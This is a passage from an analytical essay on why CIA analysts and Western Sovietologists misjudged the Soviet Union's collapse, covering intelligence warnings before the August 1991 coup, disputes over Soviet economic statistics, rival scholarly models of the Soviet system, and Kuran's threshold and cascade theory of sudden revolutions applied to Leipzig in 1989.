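Kolt predicted a coup and identified who would carry it out, their motive and the likely result. He gave no date or probability, and he was much too cautious about how quickly a coup would fail. Even so, few forecasts from any source came as close to what happened in August 1991. In May, CIA analysts added that power would shift decisively to the republics within a year unless a "traditionalist coup" prevented it.

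The final "gate" was the signing of the new union treaty, which Gorbachev had set for 20 August. Once the treaty was in force, the hard-liners would find it much harder to act. On the morning of 17 August, Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, handed President George H. W. Bush the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's summary of the most important intelligence. In it, the CIA warned that time was running out for the hard-liners, and the plotters moved against Gorbachev the next day.

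Berkowitz compares the accounts of that morning in Bush's and Gates's memoirs. Gates remembered a clear warning. By his account, the CIA had said in advance what would push the conservatives to act, those conditions now held, and the brief gave a "strong chance" of action within a few days. Bush recalled that Gates had thought the threat serious, but added that they had "no specific information on what might happen or when". The two men agree on nearly all the facts, but Gates counted a well-founded inference as a warning and Bush wanted a report of an actual plan.

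The CIA would have needed a source among the plotters to satisfy Bush, and even Gorbachev did not have one. Gates's standard is more reasonable, because analysis can hardly do better than narrow the timing of a coup to a few days. Gates was not a neutral witness, though, since he was about to become director of the CIA.

Berkowitz adds that the administration was unprepared mainly because it had chosen to keep working with Gorbachev. A presidential directive of September 1989 was based on the assumption that the Soviet leadership would stay in place. On 19 August 1991, during the coup, Bush wrote in his diary that events had vindicated this policy. He believed that backing Yeltsin instead would have led to a far worse military crackdown. A more precise warning might therefore have changed very little.

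The brief of 17 August also concerned the coup, which was only a trigger for the union's collapse. On that Saturday the plotters could still have won, or they could have lost and a smaller union survived. The CIA deserves a very good mark for warning of the coup and a lower one for forecasting the end of the union four months later, although it had predicted both that power would shift to the republics and that any attempt to reverse this would be weak.

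### How large the Soviet economy was

Much of the criticism was about numbers. The CIA re-estimated Soviet growth several times, and Trachtenberg collected three sets of its results, in per cent per year:

| Period | Estimated in 1967 | Estimated in 1982 | Estimated in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 1956–60 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 1961–65 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 1966–70 | | 5.2 | 4.9 |
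| 1971–75 | | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1976–80 | | 3.0 (to 1979) | 1.9 |
| 1981–85 | | | 1.8 |

The 1990 figures are lower than the 1982 figures in every period, so the agency had overestimated growth. Even the 1990 figures may have been too high, since Berkowitz accepts that growth in the early 1980s was close to zero. An error of two percentage points a year adds up to about 22 per cent over a decade. But all three sets of figures show the economy slowing, which was the point the analysts were trying to make.

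The CIA's estimates of the size of the Soviet economy were less accurate. It put Soviet output in 1975 at 58 per cent of American output. Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent his career on such comparisons, later estimated that the ratio peaked at about that time at 45 per cent, which would make the CIA's figure nearly 30 per cent too high. Moynihan had said that the agencies estimated the Soviet economy at about three times its real size, which would mean that it was only about 19 per cent as large as America's. Trachtenberg doubts that so small an economy could have supported the Soviet armed forces. He also quotes Maddison as calling the CIA's growth estimates "the best documented and most reasonable" available.

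The CIA's method of comparing the two economies was part of the problem. Each country's output looks relatively larger when valued at the other country's prices, so the agency made one comparison in roubles and another in dollars and took their geometric mean. In a March 1989 paper, its analysts wrote that Soviet output had once reached almost 60 per cent of the American level. MacEachin concedes that the two underlying figures were more than 25 percentage points apart; they might have been 48 and 74 per cent, for example. He also concedes that the agency probably allowed too little for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

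Critics often cited the CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987, which listed East Germany's output per person as slightly higher than West Germany's. MacEachin traces this to two teams that had converted the figures into dollars in different ways. Another CIA handbook from the same year put West Germany 32 per cent ahead. The mistake was careless, but it did not reflect the analysts' view of the two countries.

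The critics are right on one general point. FPRI's *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018) warns that elaborate models can turn poor and possibly manipulated data into results that look objective and precise. A reader who remembered only "60 per cent" from the March 1989 paper would have missed its comparison of Soviet consumption per person with that of Mexico and Brazil.

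### Whether better figures would have implied collapse

MacEachin asks what would have changed if the analysts had written "about 50 per cent" or "two-fifths" instead of 60 per cent. Probably little would have changed, because they already thought that the economy was failing and that this would cause political trouble. A lower figure would have made the same argument a little stronger. Poverty also does not bring down a state by itself, as the survival of Mexico and Brazil shows.

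Slow growth does not imply collapse either. The growth equation predicts a slide towards stagnation, and a country can stagnate for a very long time. Berkowitz cites North Korea and Belarus, whose regimes survived under ruthless leaders, and China, which changed its economy and kept the party in charge. An analyst in 1980 with perfect data on the Soviet economy could not have known which of these paths Moscow would take.

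Better output figures would have made the most difference to estimates of the military burden. In 1988 the American agencies thought that defence took 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output. If output was as much smaller as Maddison's figures suggest, the same forces took about 19 to 22 per cent. The higher share would have given analysts a reason to expect a Soviet leader to seek arms control and economic reform sooner, but it would not have shown whether he would lose control of the reforms.

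MacEachin argues that economic and social conditions made it inevitable that "something would happen", but that people determined what it was. The first claim is too vague to test. The second is more convincing, since another leader might have left the old system alone for years. Trying to change it was dangerous, and economists could see that without knowing whether Soviet output was 58 or 45 per cent of America's. In a 1966 paper for Congress, which Trachtenberg quotes, three of them wrote that even modest reforms might carry the Soviet Union much further than the reformers intended, and that the changes might come quickly.

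## Why academic specialists expected the system to last

Nobody could tell from output figures whether a Soviet leader would lose control of his own reforms. That was a question for specialists in Soviet politics, most of whom worked in universities. In 1987 they were arguing about how far Gorbachev would go. Archie Brown, an Oxford political scientist, thought important change was possible. William Odom, an American general who then ran the National Security Agency, was much more doubtful. Lipset and Bence quote both men and point out that they agreed Gorbachev could not leave the communist system behind. In 1988, three years before the system collapsed, Jerry Hough of Duke University called it "wildly optimistic" to think that it would shatter within five to ten years, as the historian Theodore Draper recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1992.

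Since the Soviet collapse, specialists have often blamed one another for failing to foresee it. Their explanations include political bias, bad theory, Soviet secrecy, and the way universities train and reward people.

### Political bias

Martin Malia, a historian at Berkeley, made the harshest accusation in *The Soviet Tragedy*, which the journalist David Remnick reviewed in The New York Review of Books in 1994. Malia argued that the Soviet Union was an ideology in power, and that its attempt to abolish property and markets required force. He thought Western scholars missed this and came to describe the Soviet Union as "just another society" because the socialist promise of equality appealed to them, especially once the Vietnam War had turned them against their own governments.

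Walter Laqueur (1991), another historian critical of the field, described how such a belief can survive almost any evidence. A sympathiser, he wrote, can always say that the idea was sound but Russia was too backward for it, or that Lenin and Stalin spoiled it. Laqueur was writing about Western Marxism in general, so his account does not show that Sovietologists gave in to this temptation.

The historian Robert Conquest and his allies accused some specialists of falling for Soviet propaganda, and there is some direct evidence that a few did. In 1979 Hough rewrote a standard textbook by his late teacher, Merle Fainsod. Conquest, a fierce critic of Hough, counted sixty references to forced labour camps in Fainsod's index and none in Hough's. But the accusers often treated very different people as one group. In October 1990, The Christian Science Monitor's *The Perils of Russia-Watching* named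 Hough, Brown, Seweryn Bialer and Moshe Lewin among the accused. That same year Bialer wrote that Gorbachev had lost control of events, and Hough attacked him for it. Lewin had argued in 1988 that an educated, urban society had outgrown its political institutions, and Lipset and Bence count this among the better anticipations of what followed.

Sympathy for the Soviet Union is hard to blame, mainly because people who hated the country made the same mistake. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist who became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued around 1980 that history gave no grounds for expecting totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes, who also advised Reagan, called the revolution "unexpected", according to Aron, in *The Truth About The Soviet Union*. Odom recalled that the French historian Alain Besançon had taken even the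 fall of the Eastern European regimes for a trick. Malia, the field's harshest critic, told Remnick that he had given up on the Soviet Union after 1963, partly because he expected nothing good from the system but could not imagine it collapsing either. He returned to the subject in the 1980s, and in 1990 he was among the first to argue that reform communism would fail.

Lipset and Bence reply that politics misled both sides. The right thought the police and the army were too strong for anyone to overthrow the regime, while much of the left thought the regime was improving or broadly on its side. This is probably true, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected specialists' forecasts in the 1980s, also found that neither camp had seen the collapse coming. But it weakens the accusation of bias, because if sympathy and hostility both led people to expect the system to last, a change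 in the field's political balance would not have produced a better forecast. Bias explains the reasons each side gave, and may explain why they were so slow to listen to each other, but it does not explain the conclusion they shared.

### Two models of the Soviet system

In the 1950s and early 1960s, most specialists used the totalitarian model. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski classed Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union together as a new kind of regime. Friedrich and Brzezinski listed six features: an official ideology, a single party usually led by one man, a terroristic police force, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons, and a centrally directed economy.

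Someone who accepted this description would expect the regime to last, because the party absorbs or destroys every independent organisation, and people who cannot organise cannot overthrow a government. The rulers also have no reason to relax their control. Such a regime would end only if a foreign army defeated it, as happened to Hitler's.

The assumption about the rulers was the weak point. *Looking Back at Sovietology* (Abele, 1990) is a 1989 interview with Odom and Alexander Dallin, a Stanford historian with more liberal views. Dallin says that totalitarianism as scholars defined it in the 1950s "did not allow for serious change within the political system". Specialists had therefore been slow to believe that Khrushchev was really dismantling Stalin's terror, and they would later be surprised by serious change again.

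From the late 1960s, a younger generation of scholars replaced this model with a pluralist one. Some had spent months in the Soviet Union on academic exchanges and had seen people living ordinary private lives, which did not fit the picture of a society of isolated, terrified individuals. They assumed that any modern country contains competing interests, and argued that Soviet ministries, regions, the army and the professions pressed theirs within the party while the leaders kept a balance between them. On this view, a government that responds to the main interests in society can adjust to trouble without breaking. Hough ended his 1979 textbook by concluding that any future change was "highly likely to retain the framework of the present system".

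Stephen Cohen of Princeton University made the best case for the younger scholars, who became known as revisionists. He argued that the older totalitarian school had mistaken Stalin's terror for the whole of Soviet political life, and so had missed the gradual movement away from it that was already under way in the 1950s. The criticism was fair, but Lipset and Bence observe that it applies equally to the revisionists, whose account did not allow for a change that destroyed the system.

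Odom objected that in the 1970s, when interest groups were supposedly multiplying, the KGB was methodically destroying the Soviet human rights groups. Officials did bargain with one another, but this was no evidence of whether the public accepted them. Dallin partly agreed. He thought scholars had been right to look for factions behind the party's united front but wrong to treat Soviet interest groups like American ones.

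Odom also argued that specialists should have kept the older model and asked what would happen to the other five features once the terror stopped. Local officials who no longer feared Moscow would steal, fake their production figures and build private networks, and the centre would slowly lose its hold. This describes the Brezhnev years well and points towards fragmentation, but Odom worked it out in retrospect. Brzezinski came closer at the time, naming "political disintegration" in 1970 as one possible result of the party's rigidity. But in the late 1980s even he thought prolonged turmoil was the most likely outcome for the next several years, and did not expect a quick end.

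Each school got part of the forecast right. Hough had studied the ages and careers of Soviet officials and concluded that a generation of reformers would take over in the 1980s. Dallin credits him with anticipating both Gorbachev's rise and the turn to reform. The totalitarian school did not expect a reformer, but its members better understood what reform would do. In 1987 Odom correctly wrote that if Gorbachev wanted a fundamental change of system, "the chances that he can control it are small, virtually nil". But he assumed that a Soviet leader would not start what he could not control, so he concluded that Gorbachev must want something more limited.

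Anyone who believed both that reform was likely and that the system could not absorb it would have expected a reformer to come to power and then lose control. Few people held both beliefs, because each school had built its case on the other's errors. Pluralists who expected reform usually thought the system could absorb it. This division explains more than bias does, since it accounts for specifically what each side got right and wrong.

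### A closed society

Soviet secrecy made the country harder to study. Visiting scholars saw few archives, travelled little and worked under surveillance. After Malia left Moscow in 1963, the KGB searched the home of a friend to whom he had brought letters from émigrés, and *Pravda* denounced Malia as a CIA agent. Dallin said that specialists had lacked good information on the economy and public morale, partly because Soviet authorities falsified it.

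Specialists also made too little use of the information they had. Remnick remembers a Washington audience groaning when Igor Birman, an émigré economist, correctly insisted that Western governments were greatly overestimating Soviet economic strength. The most useful evidence on the nationalities was also available. In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Edward Corcoran showed that the only extensive opposition movements in the country were ethnic, and argued that the regime avoided discussing economic decentralisation for fear of encouraging nationalism. David Kowaleski, in another thesis, counted 427 protests between 1967 and 1977, 62 per cent of which concerned nationality.

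Better data would have revealed more decay, but probably not an approaching collapse. Aron points out that output was still growing slowly in the mid-1980s. The budget deficit was less than 2 per cent of output in 1985 and still below 9 per cent in 1989. Wages adjusted for inflation rose until 1990. The wage figure is less reassuring than it looks, because official prices hardly moved and people could not always find anything to buy with the extra money. Even so, these figures did not suggest that the country would collapse by 1991. The Soviet leaders had far better access to information than foreign academics, and Gorbachev still believed that he could reform the system and preserve it. Dallin nevertheless said that poor data was "no excuse", because some of his colleagues' estimates were simply wrong.

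### Training and careers

Perhaps most specialists never asked whether the Soviet Union might end. Kennedy-Pipe (1999), in *Getting it right, getting it wrong*, summarizes the international relations scholar Michael Cox's argument for this view. Cox argued that universities train academics to study small subjects closely, that academics tend to look down on prediction, and that social scientists are better at explaining stable structures than sudden change. He thought it mattered even more that nearly everyone took the country's continued existence for granted.

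The political scientist Peter Rutland collected the best evidence. For a review in *Sovietology* (Rutland 1990), he obtained nearly all of the 87 doctoral theses on Soviet domestic politics that students in the United States and Canada completed between 1976 and 1987. Only 17 of the students appeared to have done any research in the Soviet Union, and 18 apparently used no sources in Russian. Theses on the nationalities concentrated on Ukraine and Uzbekistan. Rutland found none on nationalism in the Baltic republics, the Caucasus, Belorussia or Moldavia, a gap he called "stunning". Very few students examined the Communist Party itself.

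Many of the students chose subjects because the material was easy to get. Roger Blough coded 500 speeches and articles by Politburo members to identify factions. In his results, two men whom most specialists regarded as highly conservative appeared as the keenest advocates of reform and discipline. Rutland compared much of this work to looking for lost keys under a street light because the place where they fell is too dark.

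His survey covers beginners, so it cannot explain the errors of senior scholars such as Hough or Pipes. Concern for their reputations may have mattered more. Dallin had written in 1973, in *Bias and Blunders in American Studies on the USSR*, that even well-informed Americans had predicted "time and again" that the Soviet regime was about to collapse. A careful scholar could conclude that only cranks and propagandists made such forecasts. The political scientist J. David Singer recalls in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* that in 1985 he and several colleagues declined invitations to a conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia", because the Unification Church, a Korean religious movement, was behind it and many of the speakers were ardent cold warriors. After reading the four volumes of papers, Singer decided that the conference had been serious and that he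 owed the organisers an apology.

Singer also blames money. Government contracts, consulting fees and security clearances went to people who took the Soviet threat seriously, which he thinks discouraged them from imagining that it might disappear. His account is openly impressionistic, but it explains why hawks as well as doves avoided the question.

The 1969 book on the Soviet future provides a small test. By Lipset and Bence's count, four of its six non-academic contributors considered collapse a serious possibility, compared with two of the eight academics. Fourteen people are too few to prove anything, and the journalists among them may also have been more hostile to communism. Lipset and Bence suggest that the gap arose because scholars wanted to explain how the system worked and so looked for whatever held it together, while critics outside the universities looked for whatever might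 break it.

Some specialists reject the criticism altogether. According to Kennedy-Pipe, the historian Robert Daniels defended the field by pointing out that it included historians, geographers and anthropologists who had never claimed to predict anything. Stephen White, a political scientist, added that by the late 1980s most of the profession agreed that the Soviet system was in deep crisis. Both points are fair, but Soviet newspapers were also reporting the crisis by then. Governments had funded Soviet studies because they feared the Soviet Union, so it was reasonable to ask specialists how long that state would last.

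### How open the outcome was

The best defence of the specialists is that the outcome was still open when they made their forecasts. If the Soviet Union could easily have survived, it was sensible to expect that it would, and the specialists were unlucky.

Those who think the collapse was more or less bound to happen point to how the system was built. Malia thought it could not last long in a softer form, because everything depended on the party's monopoly of power. Pipes argued in Commentary's *Russia's Chance* that the communists had destroyed every independent organisation, so when the leaders decided in the mid-1980s to share some authority with society, they found no partner, only "millions of atomized individuals". Rodric Braithwaite, the British ambassador in Moscow from 1988 to 1991, says in History Today's *Could the Soviet Union Have Survived?* that nobody has suggested a convincing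 alternative scenario.

Such accounts are much easier to believe after the event. The sociologist Walder (1994) noted that the crisis looked cumulative and inexorable in hindsight, although a few years earlier an observer could have been struck by how little the same problems seemed to shake these regimes. The structural argument is also incomplete, because it explains why loosening the system was dangerous but not why anyone loosened it.

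Some historians emphasise Gorbachev's role in the collapse. Brown argued in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that radical reform brought on the economic crisis, and that the crisis had not forced the leaders to reform. Even Gorbachev's rival Boris Yeltsin wrote that Gorbachev could have carried on like Brezhnev, and that the country's resources and the people's patience would have outlasted him. Draper contrasted Gorbachev, who tried to loosen both the economy and the party's control, with Lenin, who in 1921 let peasants and small traders return to the market while banning all opposition.

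Cohen went furthest, arguing in a 2004 article that the Soviet system could have been reformed and largely had been. By 1990 the country had contested elections, a freer press and the beginnings of a market, so he saw no reason to think that reform and survival were incompatible. But these changes had been in place for only a year or two when the state broke up, too short a time to show that the system could survive them.

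Stephen Kotkin and Vladislav Zubok take intermediate positions. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Kotkin described a weak system that could have lasted for years, protected by an enormous army and police force. He argued that Gorbachev brought it down by dismantling the central party apparatus, which had tied the republics to Moscow. Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) gives more weight to blunders in economic policy and Gorbachev's reluctance to use force. A 1987 law let state enterprises keep much of their profit before they faced any competition. One silk factory in Tajikistan responded by raising prices and cutting output and staff, and by 1990 its profits had risen by more than 70 per cent.

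Malia and Pipes describe the preconditions for the collapse, Brown and Zubok describe what triggered it, and an explanation needs both. The remaining disagreement is over how likely it was that someone would do what Gorbachev did. By Kramer's account, Gorbachev only narrowly won the appointment. But Brezhnev's generation was dying, Hough had seen that younger men with different ideas were waiting, and any of them would have faced the same stagnant economy. Some kind of reformer was therefore fairly likely to take power, but he was not likely to give up the party's monopoly and then refuse to shoot.

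The role of force is the hardest part to judge. Gorbachev said in 2006 that using lethal force to hold the union together had never occurred to him. That cannot be quite right, because under his leadership security forces put down protests in Kazakhstan with bloodshed in December 1986 and killed people in Vilnius in 1991. But he never used force consistently, and the men who overthrew him in August 1991 were hardly more determined. According to The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death*, they had wanted a coup that looked legal, and the plan failed when they realised they would have to arrest Yeltsin.

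A more ruthless Soviet leadership might have kept power, as governments elsewhere did. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of protesters, possibly more, in Beijing, and the Communist Party kept control of politics and the press while it continued to free the economy. North Korea's rulers stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In Belarus, a former Soviet republic, Alexander Lukashenko stayed in office after enormous protests in 2020 because the police obeyed him and Russia backed him. These cases are strong evidence that poverty, stagnation and public anger do not bring down a regime whose forces are willing to suppress opposition. A leader's order to use force is not always enough, however. Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his forces to shoot protesters in Romania in December 1989 but lost power when the army changed sides.

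The comparisons are weaker evidence about whether the union could have survived. Neither China nor North Korea consisted of fifteen national republics with their own parliaments and a constitutional right to leave, and Belarus had been one of those republics. The Chinese party was also younger. Lipset and Bence note that the men who had made the Chinese revolution were still in charge and believed in their right to rule, while the Soviet regime had lasted 74 years and outlived its founders. A Soviet leader who copied China might have preserved party rule for a long time, but it is much less clear that he could have held the Baltic republics forever without frequent violence.

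If the outcome depended so much on Gorbachev's choices, specialists can be excused for failing to predict the collapse but not for ruling it out, because a confident forecast of survival was as unjustified as a confident forecast of collapse. Hough made such a forecast in 1988, when he wrote that it "seems certain" that Gorbachev would have enough success to keep the country stable well into the 1990s.

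### What a specialist could have said in 1985

Dallin thought it unfair to judge scholars by whether they predicted particular events, and pointed out that Khrushchev had failed to foresee his own removal. But he said analysts should at least have thought the actual outcome possible. By this standard, a specialist in 1985 needed to describe how collapse could happen and treat it as a real possibility, but did not need to call it likely or name a date.

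Every part of such a description was already in print. The CIA had explained why growth would stay low. Hough had predicted a change of generation and a turn to reform. Three economists had told Congress in 1966 that modest reforms might go much further than the reformers intended. Kennan had argued that the country's strength depended on the unity of the party, and Carrère d'Encausse had identified the borders along which the country might split. In 1984 Pipes wrote that a "revolutionary situation" could develop, in which the rulers could no longer rule in the old way, but he left open whether it would end in reform or revolution.

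Hardly anyone forecast a change of regime in the Soviet Union, but at least one person did at about the right time, so the forecast was possible. *Voorspellen*, a Dutch essay, describes a conference held early in Gorbachev's rule. Most of the speakers doubted that he would change very much, but Richard Burks thought there was a large chance of a crisis on the scale of a landslide, leading to a change of regime.

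A reasonable specialist might have written something like this in 1985: "The system will probably survive the next ten years. The main danger comes from reform. If a leader weakens the party's control over politics, he may be unable to stop the process, and the union could then break up along the borders of the republics."

Rough probabilities would have made this more useful. Suppose the specialist gave a one-in-three chance that a leader would weaken the party's control within ten years, and a one-in-three chance that party rule would then collapse. Suppose also that the chance of collapse without such a reform was 3 per cent. The overall chance of collapse would be

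1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.03 ≈ 0.13, or about 13 per cent.

These numbers are only illustrative, and another specialist could have defended higher or lower ones. Writing the forecast this way makes it clear when to change it. In mid-1988, the year Hough told his readers that stability was certain, the party began to give up its dominant position. The reform that had been a one-in-three possibility was now under way, so the chance of collapse should have risen at once from 13 per cent to about 33 per cent, even without new information about the economy.

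## How a stable-looking regime can fall suddenly

A specialist who had raised their estimate of the chance of collapse from 13 per cent in 1985 to 33 per cent in 1988 could still have been astonished by how fast it came. In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the East German leader, said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. He lost office that October, and the Wall opened three weeks later. His police, army and party were about as large in October as in January, so their size cannot explain his fall.

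Scholars have offered two main explanations for such sudden falls. One is that citizens had been hiding their opposition and revealed it all at once. The other is that officials stopped obeying because they expected their colleagues to stop too.

### Private and public preferences

Seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, the economist Timur Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a theory of why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. A person's *private preference* is the political position they would take in a secret ballot, and their *public preference* is the position they show to other people. Social or official pressure can lead people to express a public preference that differs from their private one, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. For example, someone who hates the government may march in its parades.

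In the model, each person must publicly support either the government or the opposition, and considers both reputation and integrity when choosing. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters and penalizes everyone else, and can do more of both as it grows. People also dislike pretending, especially if they have strong views, so they care about integrity too.

Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition). Let *S* be the share of people whom he or she expects to support the opposition openly. The person compares

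supporting the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

supporting the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

where *f* and *F* are the reputational rewards from each side and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. As *S* rises, the opposition's rewards grow and the government's shrink. The value of *S* at which the two lines are equal is the person's *threshold*, the share of others who must openly oppose the regime before he or she will do so.

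The simplest possible functions show what moves a threshold. Suppose that honesty is worth *x* to an open opponent and 1 − *x* to an open supporter, and that each side's rewards equal its share of the public. Suppose also that the police and the party can add an extra *c* to the advantage of staying loyal. A person then joins the opposition when

*S* + *x* > (1 − *S*) + *c* + (1 − *x*), which gives *S* > 1 − *x* + *c*/2.

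Someone with a private preference of 0.9 has a threshold of 20 per cent when *c* is 0.2. If the police become more lenient and *c* falls to zero, the threshold drops to 10 per cent, even though the person's opinion of the government has not changed.

Kuran leaves the benefits of a successful revolution out of these formulas because he assumes that people ignore the effect of their own choice on whether the regime survives, which is almost zero. Gordon Tullock, another economist, had made the same assumption in 1974, but he also left out integrity, so in his version people change sides as soon as they would be better off doing so. Adding integrity helps to explain why some of the Shah of Iran's supporters stayed loyal even after he had fallen, at great risk to themselves.

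### A society of ten people

The idea of a threshold came from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting alone, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot stops at one person. A newspaper would probably describe a violent mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, even though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

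In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied his own theory to Eastern Europe and credited Granovetter's article. His example is a society of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition is 10 per cent. It stays there because everyone else has a threshold of at least 20 per cent.

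Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad experience with an official, which lowers that person's threshold to 10. That person joins the open opposition, raising it to 20 per cent. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 30, and so on until 90 per cent openly oppose the regime. Only the person with a threshold of 100 holds out. This is a *cascade*, a chain in which each person's open defection brings others past their thresholds.

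The result depends on details that nobody could observe. The table compares this society with two others. In each of those two, one person's threshold falls from 20 to 10.

| Thresholds at the start | Average | Open opposition before | Open opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% | 90% |
| 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 48 | 10% | 20% |
| 0, and nine people at 20 | 18 | 10% | 100% |

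The first two societies differ in only one person's threshold, yet the same small shock overthrows one government and barely affects the other. People in the third society are much readier to rebel, but their society looks just as calm as the others before the shock. This may be why discontent predicts unrest so poorly. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

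In Kuran's full model, a society can settle at more than one level of opposition. In one of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government, but if people expected more than 50 per cent opposition, it would rise to 80 per cent and stay there. In another, expecting more than 20 per cent would take it from zero to 100. He measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible jump minus the level of expected opposition needed to trigger it. This gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first example and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. The second government is in far more danger, although both have unanimous public support.

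### What sets off a cascade

Growing discontent may not bring down a regime on its own. If punishment is harsh enough, even people who detest the government will not be the first to protest, so anger can build for years without anyone acting on it. Kuran argues that something must also change what people expect others to do or the rewards and punishments they face.

Governments often make that change themselves. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, thought that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. The Shah of Iran did not want to appear to give in to President Carter's human rights campaign, so he acted first, giving the press more freedom and allowing open trials for civilians in military courts. These measures were popular, but they also made criticism safer and showed critics how many others agreed with them. *Concessions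 and Information Cascades in Autocracies* (Kishishita, Takagi and Tung, 2019) presents a formal model of Tocqueville's observation, in which a concession can set off a cascade. Glasnost was a much larger concession of this kind.

Accidents can also bring down a regime that looks stable. On 23 February 1917, people in Petrograd were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, off-duty soldiers were wandering about, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Together they formed a crowd that none of them had planned. The city's usual regiments were at the front, and the new recruits who had replaced them would not hold the crowd back. The Tsar fell within four days. Two days before he fell, the Tsarina blamed the unrest on hooligans and thought they would probably have stayed at home if the weather had been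 very cold.

The leaders of a revolution may be little better than its victims at foreseeing its success. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest, but in public he said the opposite. In December, a month before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere Khomeini could live after his French visa expired.

Similar events can occur many times before one sets off a revolution. Kuran told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that dozens of people had set themselves on fire before the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi did so in December 2010. His case was on video, many Tunisians could identify with him, and the protests that followed brought down the government. Anyone who had predicted the same outcome after each earlier case would have been wrong dozens of times.

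### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

East Germany soon provided a real case to compare with the theory. The Nikolaikirche, a church in central Leipzig, had held prayers for peace on Monday evenings since the early 1980s. In September 1989 people began to march through the city afterwards. Estimates differ, but by most accounts several thousand people marched on 25 September and 10,000 to 20,000 on 2 October. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, more than 100,000 a week later, and 200,000 or more on 23 October. Leipzig had just over half a million inhabitants, though many of the marchers came from elsewhere.

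The march of 9 October was the turning point. East German leaders had defended the killings in Beijing four months earlier, and a militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to stop the protesters with armed force. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and the security forces let the crowd pass. The value of *c* in the formula above fell sharply that evening for everyone in the country. Honecker lost his post nine days later.

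Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) emphasises what people learn from a large crowd, whereas in Kuran's model they join one mainly because it is safer. The public learns very little from a march by a few hundred well-known dissidents, who would march under almost any government. When tens of thousands of ordinary people march, each with a job or a university place to lose, the public learns that discontent is far more common than anyone had realised. How much people learn depends on how far the turnout exceeds expectations and who turns up. If they conclude from the marches that the regime is bad enough, it loses public support and falls.

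Unlike a model with fixed thresholds, Lohmann's approach can also explain why crowds shrink. She identified five separate cycles of protest in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In a simple threshold model, people who have joined have no reason to leave while the crowd is still large. But if they march partly to make something known, they can stop once everyone knows it.

Both accounts probably put too much weight on total numbers. As *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* (2012) points out, people surely care more about what their friends and colleagues do than about strangers in a distant city. A Leipzig factory worker might have marched because five workmates were going, without knowing the total. Researchers can add such networks to their simulations, but the same essay warns that the importance of networks is then an assumption of the model, not a finding.

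In February and March 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes. Another 18 per cent said they had expected it, but not so fast, and 76 per cent had been completely surprised. People tend to exaggerate their own foresight, so the true share who expected it was probably lower. Such widespread surprise is consistent with people having hidden their views from one another, but also with most people having changed their minds in the autumn of 1989, so the poll does not show that the opposition had been there all along.

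### Whether the theory could be wrong

Theodore Draper complained in The New York Review of Books that Kuran's theory "permits us to predict anything and its opposite or nothing at all". Nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, so one can always conclude that they were low enough for a cascade if the regime falls, or slightly too high if it survives.

Kuran replied in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) that critics could prove him wrong by producing a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing. This defends only his claim that such surprises are unavoidable. Someone could agree that nobody can predict when a revolution will happen and still doubt that hidden preferences do much to cause it. Draper's complaint also applies to a more recent example. According to Mounk, Kuran wrote after Donald Trump's election in 2016 that American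 opinion might cascade to the right. Mounk told him that this clearly had not happened, but because Kuran had only called it possible, that did not count against his theory.

A better defence is that the theory can be checked against things other than the date of a collapse. If it is right, a government that people sincerely support should not fall in this way. Crowds should grow fastest just after the authorities show that they will not shoot, as happened in Leipzig. New rulers should distrust their own followers, since some joined only because everyone else had. Kuran notes that Iran's Islamic government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had marched against the Shah before his defeat was certain. Other factors, such as ordinary rivalry for power, could also explain this, but most theories of revolution based on popular grievances would not predict it.

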